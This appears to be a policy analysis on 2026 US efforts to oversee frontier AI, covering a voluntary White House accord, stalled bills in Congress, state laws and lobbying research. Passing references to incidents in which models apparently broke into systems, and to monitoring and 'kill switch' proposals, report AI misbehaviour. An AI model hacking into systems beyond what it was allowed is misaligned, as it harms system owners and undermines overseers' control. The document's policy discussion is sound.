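Government supervision would also have helped answer a complaint from Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. His objection is fair when three competitors set the standards for their whole industry, and one of the usual answers is a public supervisor with the power to reject their rules. Without that supervisor, SAFA's founders would need a different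 answer, such as a board they don't control.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Trump publicly dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On 14 September he telephoned Nvidia chief Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. At the same conference, Huang called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible". Yet senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

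### The accord of 29 September

What Trump eventually signed came mainly, if not entirely, from outside those meetings. The idea began in a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, when they sat together at the state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor and Politico reports that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and that Huang gathered support among the guests before a White House lunch on 29 September.

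This account also relies on anonymous sources, but it is better supported than either version of the August call. Two more sources confirmed Semafor's story, and Politico cited five people who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so there may be fewer separate sources than the combined count.

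News reports give the accord two different titles. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Stan and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". But all four reports give the same date, signatories and four layers of controls, so they describe the same one-page agreement, which Londono welcomed.

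Under the accord, each company that signed undertakes to:

1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
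4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Its weakness is that the auditor examines whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the company decides what that intention is. If a laboratory decided that its model may give fairly detailed help with dangerous chemistry, and built a filter that reliably blocked anything beyond that point, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works. Hassabis's body would have tested the model itself against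 a standard that applied to every company.

The accord improves on a review before release by covering models during training, so it applies to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. But the four layers send reports to the company's own board, and none requires the company to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Nadella had endorsed Hassabis's more demanding idea in July, so the two companies' decision not to sign doesn't necessarily mean they wanted less oversight.

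The accord contains no penalties or deadlines. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". That second phrase fits Musk's proposal for peer review better than the accord, under which each company polices itself. Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can in principle act against a company that breaks a public promise for deceiving its customers, but terms like "robust internal controls" would be hard to enforce this way. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

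| | August plan | Film-style ratings | SAFA | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An industry body | An industry body | A body founded by three laboratories | Each company separately |
| Government supervision | Yes | No | No | No legal supervision |
| Outside check | Tests before wide release | Voluntary ratings of models | Accredited auditors, with its own testing undecided | An auditor of the company's own controls |

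The accord calls for independent auditors but does not define independence. A body that accredits auditors, such as SAFA, could supply the definition. This would work best if all six signatories accepted SAFA's judgement, but only three of them were planning SAFA.

The people who signed or praised the accord disagreed about what came next. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start" and that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". According to Basu, Sacks treated the job as done. Zuckerberg also called it a start, and said it was an accord "that the whole industry could come to". That explains much of its content, because a text that needs the approval of both Amodei and Huang can't contain much that either would refuse. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the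 companies already took some of the steps or had already promised them. The pledge on external auditors may have required more of xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, than of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Events before and after the signing gave evidence to both supporters and critics of self-policing. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no regulator had told it to. The next day the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had disregarded their staff's safety concerns well before the break-ins, as Basu noted. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the hacking incidents as a reason not to put "so much faith in self-policing", and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. To address this problem, the accord relies on the board committee, which should hear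 about warnings that executives would prefer to ignore, though whether it does will depend on who sits on it.

### What happened between October and December

Trump had said on 29 September that within days he would name someone to oversee the accord, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The name follows an executive order, signed on the day of the accord, that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

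The task force looks like the oversight Trump promised, but it is not the standards body his officials planned. A presidential task force can question companies and advise the president, but it can't fine a company or stop a release unless an existing law allows it. Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how a government agency supervises a private regulator. But he now runs an intelligence office, and his appointment does not put AI companies under the SEC.

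Trump's language softened over the autumn more than his policy did. On the day of the accord he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means something voluntary, like the accord. A company that hoped for compulsory rules could take encouragement from the remark about guardrails, but very little from what he said on 19 November.

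SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. At the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a common limit on AI capabilities by publishing essays under their own names, as one would expect if no working body yet existed to settle such questions.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The plan was a draft order that needed only Trump's signature, whereas a bill has to pass two chambers and get past a filibuster. The number of approvals required therefore can't explain why the plan stalled. An explanation has to cover why Trump did not sign, or why his staff never brought him a text he would sign.

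His own views explain much of the stall. In May he rejected the 90-day version, which asked only for voluntary access, and the August plan went further. His remarks in September also show that he doubted testing itself. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, and he expected law enforcement to catch people who used AI for harm. That approach doesn't address cases like the July break-in, in which nobody was misusing the models. But his position is consistent, and it gives him little reason to support a body that inspects models before release.

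Opposition from other companies explains the result about equally well. Zuckerberg reportedly objected in August, and six weeks later Trump signed a text that Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted. This is what one would expect if Meta's opposition was decisive, but also if Trump had never wanted a regulator and was glad to find an executive who would write him something else. The May episode doesn't separate the two explanations either, since Sacks had telephoned that day. A clear test would be a case in which Trump and the companies with access to him disagreed about whether to have a regulator, but no such case arose in 2026.

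The divisions among Trump's staff are well documented. Officials worked on guardrails for months, and those who favoured the FINRA model faced a well-connected rival proposal. 张 reports that Trump's private conversations with technology executives could slow or redirect plans that had advanced inside the White House, and that this frustrated some senior officials. These divisions can explain a delay in August. But presidents often settle staff arguments by choosing a side, so division is a weaker explanation for why the eventual choice included no government supervision, unless Trump already leaned that way.

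Trump gave competition with China as his reason in May, and repeated it in September and November. After he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, he said he saw no reason to do more, "because we're leading". There is no reason to doubt that he means it. But concern about China did not rule out all intervention. The Commerce Department had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models in June, and in late August the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite Nvidia's objections. Concern about China seems to have counted against rules that might slow American companies and in favour of rules that would hurt Chinese ones. Zuckerberg also used this argument, so it can't be fully separated from company lobbying.

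The evidence is weakest for a struggle over which agency would lead. Bessent's reported role, OpenAI's preference for CAISI and the choice of an intelligence chief for the task force show that several institutions had a claim to lead, but not that a dispute between them stopped the order. The agencies' written comments on the draft might settle the question, if they exist and become public.

Trump's reluctance is the best-supported cause, and the split in the industry made it easy for him to act on it. He could reject the regulator that Hassabis wanted and still announce a safety agreement alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The three laboratories might have made this harder by refusing to sign anything without a government supervisor, but they would have risked getting no agreement and quarrelling with a president whose officials had already frozen one company's models.

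Even if he had signed the order, it would probably have created only a voluntary body with federal backing. Its supporters would still have needed an act of Congress to create anything stronger.

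## What stands in the way in Congress?

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no law requiring the developers of frontier models to accept testing, audits or any other safety oversight.

Members of both parties had written plenty of proposals. The table shows five prominent ones, as they stood at the end of September.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Lead department | Progress |
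|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks, audits twice a year, a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Commerce | No House floor vote |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Ted Cruz (R), John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | A duty to prevent harm, power to block unsafe models, an override of state laws | Commerce | Still under negotiation |
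| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D), Brian Schatz (D) | Enforceable standards, government access 45 days before release | Commerce | One objection stopped it on the Senate floor |
| Federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Government tests for dangers such as loss of control | Energy | Sponsors were asking for a vote |
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A means of shutting models down, and power to order it | Homeland Security | No House floor vote |

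As reporters described them, all five would give the main job to a government department. None would create the industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis proposed, the design that company leaders had praised most.

### Committees

A bill normally starts in the committee responsible for its subject, but AI concerns many committees. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June. It ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Within days Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. Scalise supported pre-emption, so he and Obernolte agreed on the part of the draft that mattered most to industry. But Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) shows that who would write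 the bill was still a problem.

In the Senate, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and was negotiating the main bill himself, so responsibility was clearer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed objections from Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat. By 29 September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election.

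Cruz blamed the bill's delay in committee on the lack of bipartisan agreement. A chairman whose party has the majority can usually get a bill through committee without the other party's votes, but a bill that only Republicans supported would have had little chance of getting the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster on the Senate floor. That threshold was therefore already holding up the bill in committee.

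### Floor time

Bills that get through committee need a place on the floor schedule, which the majority's leaders control. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. The House passed a separate bill on 16 September about the effect of data centres on energy costs, so a crowded calendar can't be the whole explanation.

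The leaders' views explain more. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies on 15 September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities, and saw no solution developed enough to get a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders on 15 September for a vote on their testing bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

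Warner tried to bypass the schedule on 29 September, while the heads of the AI companies were at the White House for the accord. He asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have given the government early access to new models and required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, saying the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

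### Sixty votes, and a case that needed only a majority

None of the five proposals reached a vote to end a filibuster. The closest thing to a test of Senate opinion came in 2025, on a measure that didn't need 60 votes.

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws into their budget bill. The House passed its version in May by 215 votes to 214. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but only if its contents concern federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal.

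The vote margin overstates opposition to the ban. Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But OpenAI, Meta and large technology investors had all wanted relief from state laws, and their support was not enough to hold together even the 50 senators that reconciliation required (with the vice president breaking a tie). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly opposed the ban, so the vote did not test what a united industry could achieve.

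### Agreement between the House and the Senate

The House passed the ban, but the Senate rejected it. The House then accepted the Senate's text because Republicans wanted the rest of the budget bill more than the ban.

A standalone AI bill would have no tax cuts to help it pass despite such a disagreement, and the drafts of 2026 differed widely. Obernolte and Trahan mainly wanted developers to disclose catastrophic risks and take steps against them. The Senate negotiators went further and were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They also wanted the government to be able to stop unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block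 unsafe models* (2026).

If both texts had passed, the House and Senate would have had to settle whether the government could block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about this.

### The president's signature

No frontier oversight bill reached Donald Trump, but he had written in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

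Trump has accepted some regulation of AI. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar had sponsored in the Senate. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409–2. Cruz and Klobuchar had therefore already got an AI-related bill past every obstacle described here when they failed to agree on frontier models in 2026. The earlier bill protected identifiable victims and had few organised opponents. It also did nothing to slow the development of models, and Trump says he fears such a slowdown.

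Trump was also open to the government owning stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that the federal government take half of each major AI firm, with enough board votes to block harmful decisions. Within days, Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, but he spoke about sharing the profits with the public, not about controlling the models.

### The bargain over state laws

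Pre-emption of state laws is the main thing Congress can offer the companies, because only a federal law can guarantee them a single set of rules. In return, legislators could demand stricter federal rules than the companies would otherwise accept. In theory, this looks like a good basis for a deal.

The difficulty is that states already have laws they would lose. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Besides publishing a safety framework, a large frontier developer must:

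- publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

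The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies choose their own methods and gives officials some means of checking the results. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

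Warner's bill shows why "stronger" is hard to define. The board it proposed could have set binding technical standards, which California can't do under SB 53. But the bill's ordinary deadline for reporting an incident was 30 days, twice as long as California's. A federal law that displaced state rules could be stronger overall and still weaken some protections.

After the Senate vote of July 2025, Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but failed in December. Obernolte and Trahan then offered a shorter version, which would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A group of House Democrats working on AI policy rejected the draft the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main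 American federation of trade unions, opposed the pre-emption clause, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety campaign group. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group also thought the federal rules did too little about advanced AI.

Democrats were not united in rejecting the draft. Lieu, a leader of the group that rejected it, said the group spoke only for itself. In September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

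The three-year limit was a sensible attempt at compromise, but it gave both sides reason for doubt. Companies would have certainty only until the freeze expired, and states would be unable to respond to new dangers for three years, during which the technology would change enormously if recent progress continued.

On 24 September the attorneys general of 23 states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols". (ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives that number, although its list names 24.) They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation to pace AI development, and decisions by leaders "unburdened by profit maximization". All but Oklahoma's were Democrats. They also said they were using existing state laws to hold the laboratories accountable. Their appeal therefore supports federal regulation but gives little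 reason to expect that states will give up their own powers to get it.

Cantwell took a similar position in the Senate. She opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. This leaves some room for a deal, because a strong enough standard might satisfy her. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

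### Why company support can cost a plan its allies

On 16 September, 20 advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders with the minimum they would accept. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release. They also wanted federal law to be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

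The first of these demands conflicts with any plan to have an industry body write the rules, even under a public supervisor. A body that only ran tests against government standards might be acceptable. The third demand conflicts with what OpenAI and Cruz each want from a federal law.

The groups argued that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. For someone who believes this, a company's endorsement can count against a plan. The company knows better than any outsider how much a rule would burden it, so its approval suggests that the burden is light.

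Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate thinks a plan is equally likely to be strict or weak, and expects companies to endorse 30% of strict plans and 90% of weak ones. If companies endorse the plan, the advocate's estimate of the chance that it is strict should fall from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. The effect disappears if companies would endorse both kinds equally often, and it is weaker when a plan is fully written, because advocates can judge the text directly. Hassabis's proposal left the date of mandatory testing open, so endorsements had more influence on how people interpreted it.

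Some critics on the left distrusted the companies' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and that the government could use existing laws. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them.

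Those who prefer to start with industry can reasonably reply that Congress is slow and the companies have the expertise. Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself and what penalties it needed, after which "we could codify some of them". He rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a hoax, so he was not simply avoiding the subject. A body set up early could develop tests and train inspectors while Congress argued, and a later law could use both.

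The argument depends on the industry body moving quickly, and SAFA had apparently still not launched by early December. Advocates also worry that a voluntary body would make Congress feel less need to act. On 29 September Johnson answered questions about legislation by praising the industry's "statement of principles", which suggests their worry has some basis.

### Election money and public opinion

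AI companies and their investors were also funding election campaigns, on different sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, who later signed the advocacy groups' letter. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and opposes removing states' powers without a strong federal law.

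These were only early commitments, but they show a large imbalance. They also complicate any claim of industry consensus. Months before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for outside oversight, Brockman and Anthropic had funded groups that disagreed about what that oversight should be. Massie doubted the money would leave any room for regulation, writing, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it."

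Public opinion favors some form of AI oversight. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The 91% figure is less useful to legislators than it looks because "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and Trump has also said that he doesn't mind them.

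A poll question is more informative if it mentions a downside of regulation. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is good evidence that voters would tolerate regulation, but the poll didn't measure how many would change their vote over it, and it was taken before the break-ins of 2026.

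### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, while Sanders called it a major issue all over the country. Both could be right if AI came up everywhere but decided few races. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, possibly because investors expected the result to matter.

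The change will help most at the first two stages. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where she was outside the main negotiations in September. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and the party argues that AI's rapid growth requires action, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported. In June, Lieu promised that his group would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year.

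Other members want new institutions inside Congress. Moran, Lieu's partner on the "kill switch" bill, joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to launch a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can build support but can't send a bill to the floor. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a more powerful body, a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee had its own authority over legislation, so a copy could end the contest between committees that hampered Obernolte and Trahan, but the chairs of existing committees would have to give up some of their power. The original is also a warning, because critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

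The elections left the filibuster and the president's veto in place. A Democratic majority with fewer than 60 senators will need Republican votes, and Republicans such as Cruz want pre-emption of state laws in exchange. Democrats could offer more pre-emption, but they would risk losing the support of the state officials and advocacy groups who want regulation most. Trump could also veto a bill that passed both chambers, and he continued to oppose robust regulation after the elections.

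## What does research on lobbying say about a united industry?

Political scientists who have tried to measure how often lobbying works generally find that an industry is far more likely to succeed at stopping a law than at getting one passed. That fits what happened in Congress in 2026. But most of this research covers companies that were resisting rules or seeking favours, and very little covers companies asking a government to restrain them.

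### When business speaks with one voice

Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that business does not do best in politics when it is united. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, to identify issues on which business as a whole agreed, and compared those positions with decades of postwar lawmaking. On those issues, business lost unless it had public backing.

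His explanation is that the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention. Voters then learn enough to punish a legislator who sides with business against them. An obscure clause that helps a single industry gets no such coverage.

Business unity and public attention tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how business would do with only one of them. Business can also campaign to change public opinion first, so a law with public backing might still be a business victory. Clawson, Neustadtl and Scott stress in *Business Unity, Business Power* that companies that compete for customers mostly act as allies in Congress. Smith could accept that, since he doubts only that unity is enough to win.

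Frontier AI isn't one of Smith's unifying issues, because most American companies are at most customers of the AI laboratories, and the firms most affected disagree with each other. Smith's point about public backing is more relevant, because poll respondents favoured safety rules by wide margins. The three laboratories that asked for oversight had the public support that Smith thinks business needs, but there was still no federal law by December.

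### The advantage of existing policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied a random sample of issues, because the famous cases that lobbying studies often start from are unusual. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

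Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot. Over four years, major changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one.

Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a side's resources and its success. They counted everyone with the same goal as one side and added up its lobbyists, donations, members and other resources. The correlation was weak mainly because rich groups usually faced other rich groups. One side had a large advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues. That side got some of the change it wanted in five of twelve cases, and kept existing policy in place in six of the seven cases where that was its goal.

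The effect of resources is clearer in a statistical model that compares each side with its opponents. The table gives the estimated chance of success within two years, with other factors held constant.

| The side's situation | A side seeking change gets at least some | A side defending existing policy keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor relative to its opponents (20th percentile) | 17% | 76% |
| Rich relative to its opponents (80th percentile) | 32% | 94% |
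| The president's administration is not against it | 24% | 88% |
| The president's administration is against it | 6% | 29% |

A rich side that wants change still fails about two times in three, while a poor side defending the status quo succeeds about three times in four. For a side seeking change, White House opposition lowers the odds of success more than money raises them. Facing a hostile administration divides the odds by about five, whereas moving from the poor end of the scale to the rich end multiplies them by about 2.3.

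Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have only a small financial advantage over Meta and Nvidia, which are also rich. The three companies also faced a president hostile to binding rules. If frontier AI resembled a typical issue in this study, the chance of a federal law within two years would have been closer to 6% than 24%.

That figure is rough because the administration was defending existing policy on only 18 of the 98 issues and pushing for change on 12. Presidents may also avoid fights they expect to lose, which would make them look more powerful than they are. The sample also includes only issues that someone was already lobbying on. The Cato Institute's review of the book highlights the point that the concerns of the poor hardly reach the congressional agenda.

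The finding that money matters little also needs careful interpretation, because existing policy is partly the result of earlier lobbying. A company that won a favorable policy ten years ago now only has to defend it. The federal government currently requires almost nothing of frontier AI developers, so a company that wants no regulator already has the policy it wants.

### Why a few companies can stop what most of them want

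A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, so its opponents can stop it by winning at any one of them. Blocking also takes less work. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) compared tactics on the same 98 issues and found that defenders of existing policy engage in far fewer activities than those who want to change it.

Opponents of a change also find it easier to agree than supporters do. On 22 of the 98 issues, two or more sides wanted different changes and worked against each other, while those who wanted no change almost always formed a single side. AI fits this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic have to settle their differences over blocked releases and state laws before they can support the same bill. Jensen Huang talks about open models and Mark Zuckerberg about delay and China, but they don't have to settle their differences because both are asking for no change.

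Companies that oppose oversight also have more at stake than its supporters, who carry on as before and save the cost of compliance if they fail. Opponents who fail have to live with a regulator, possibly for decades. So even if most of the industry prefers oversight, the minority may have more reason to spend money and lobby the president. An executive order makes their lobbying even easier, because they have only one person to persuade.

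An industry can fail to get what it wants even when conditions seem favourable. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to repeal a 3% federal tax on telecommunications. The repeal did not pass, even though the companies hated the tax and the member of Congress who led the effort could have taken credit for saving consumers millions of dollars.

But a determined minority sometimes loses. At the end of the Clinton administration, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts in the sulphur content of petrol. Oil refiners objected, while car manufacturers and environmentalists supported the rule. A new report had shown that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions much more than redesigned engines would, and the refiners struggled to rebut it. Nobody made a serious attempt to repeal the rule in Congress, and the Bush administration later extended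 it to diesel.

Supporters of AI oversight would like to repeat this, but their situation differs in three ways. The agency already had legal authority over fuel, while no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. The scientific case was also unusually clear, whereas experts still argue about how to measure a model's danger. Finally, the car manufacturers were asking for a rule on somebody else's product, which is much easier than asking for one on their own.

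### What 1,779 policy questions show about organised groups

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared these outcomes with the preferences of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and major interest groups. They concluded that economic elites and organised business groups had "substantial independent impacts" on policy, while average citizens had little or no independent influence.

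To measure the groups' position, they counted how many favoured each change and how many opposed it. With F as the number in favour and O as the number opposed, and with lukewarm groups counting as half, the index is

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1).

Because of the logarithm, each extra supporter adds less than the one before. The estimated chance of adoption was 16% when five groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47% when five strongly supported it and none opposed it. Organised support therefore made a large difference, but a change with that support was still slightly more likely to fail than succeed. This agrees with the sample of 98 issues, despite the quite different method.

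The index also shows how much opposition matters. Suppose three companies favour an AI regulator and nobody opposes it. The score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If two companies oppose it, the score falls to ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29, so two opponents cancel almost four-fifths of the value of three supporters. Gilens and Page designed the index for large national lobbies and whole industries, so this example only illustrates how it works and is not a forecast for Meta and Nvidia.

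Critics have attacked what the study implied about ordinary citizens, which is what made it famous. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. Middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, so a model has few cases it can use to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the data and found that the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions, and that the rich got their way on just over half of those.

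This criticism does less to weaken the estimate for organised groups, which matters more here. A different weakness of that estimate is that Gilens and Page took many of their groups from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that having such a lobby on one's side did not improve the chance of winning.

### Public attention before and after the incidents of 2026

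Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks business power depends on an issue's salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on company takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers care a great deal about these rules, but almost no one else pays attention to them. Legislators therefore deferred to the managers, who had expertise and lobbyists. Culpepper thought these advantages counted for more than campaign donations. His last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, gives the general rule that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

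The rule has exceptions. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper discussed Swiss referendums in which a united business community lost on executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would put small firms out of business. He also noted that noisy politics can set companies against each other. When the British government reformed its banks after the financial crisis, each bank knew that harsh rules were coming and fought for the version that would hurt it least.

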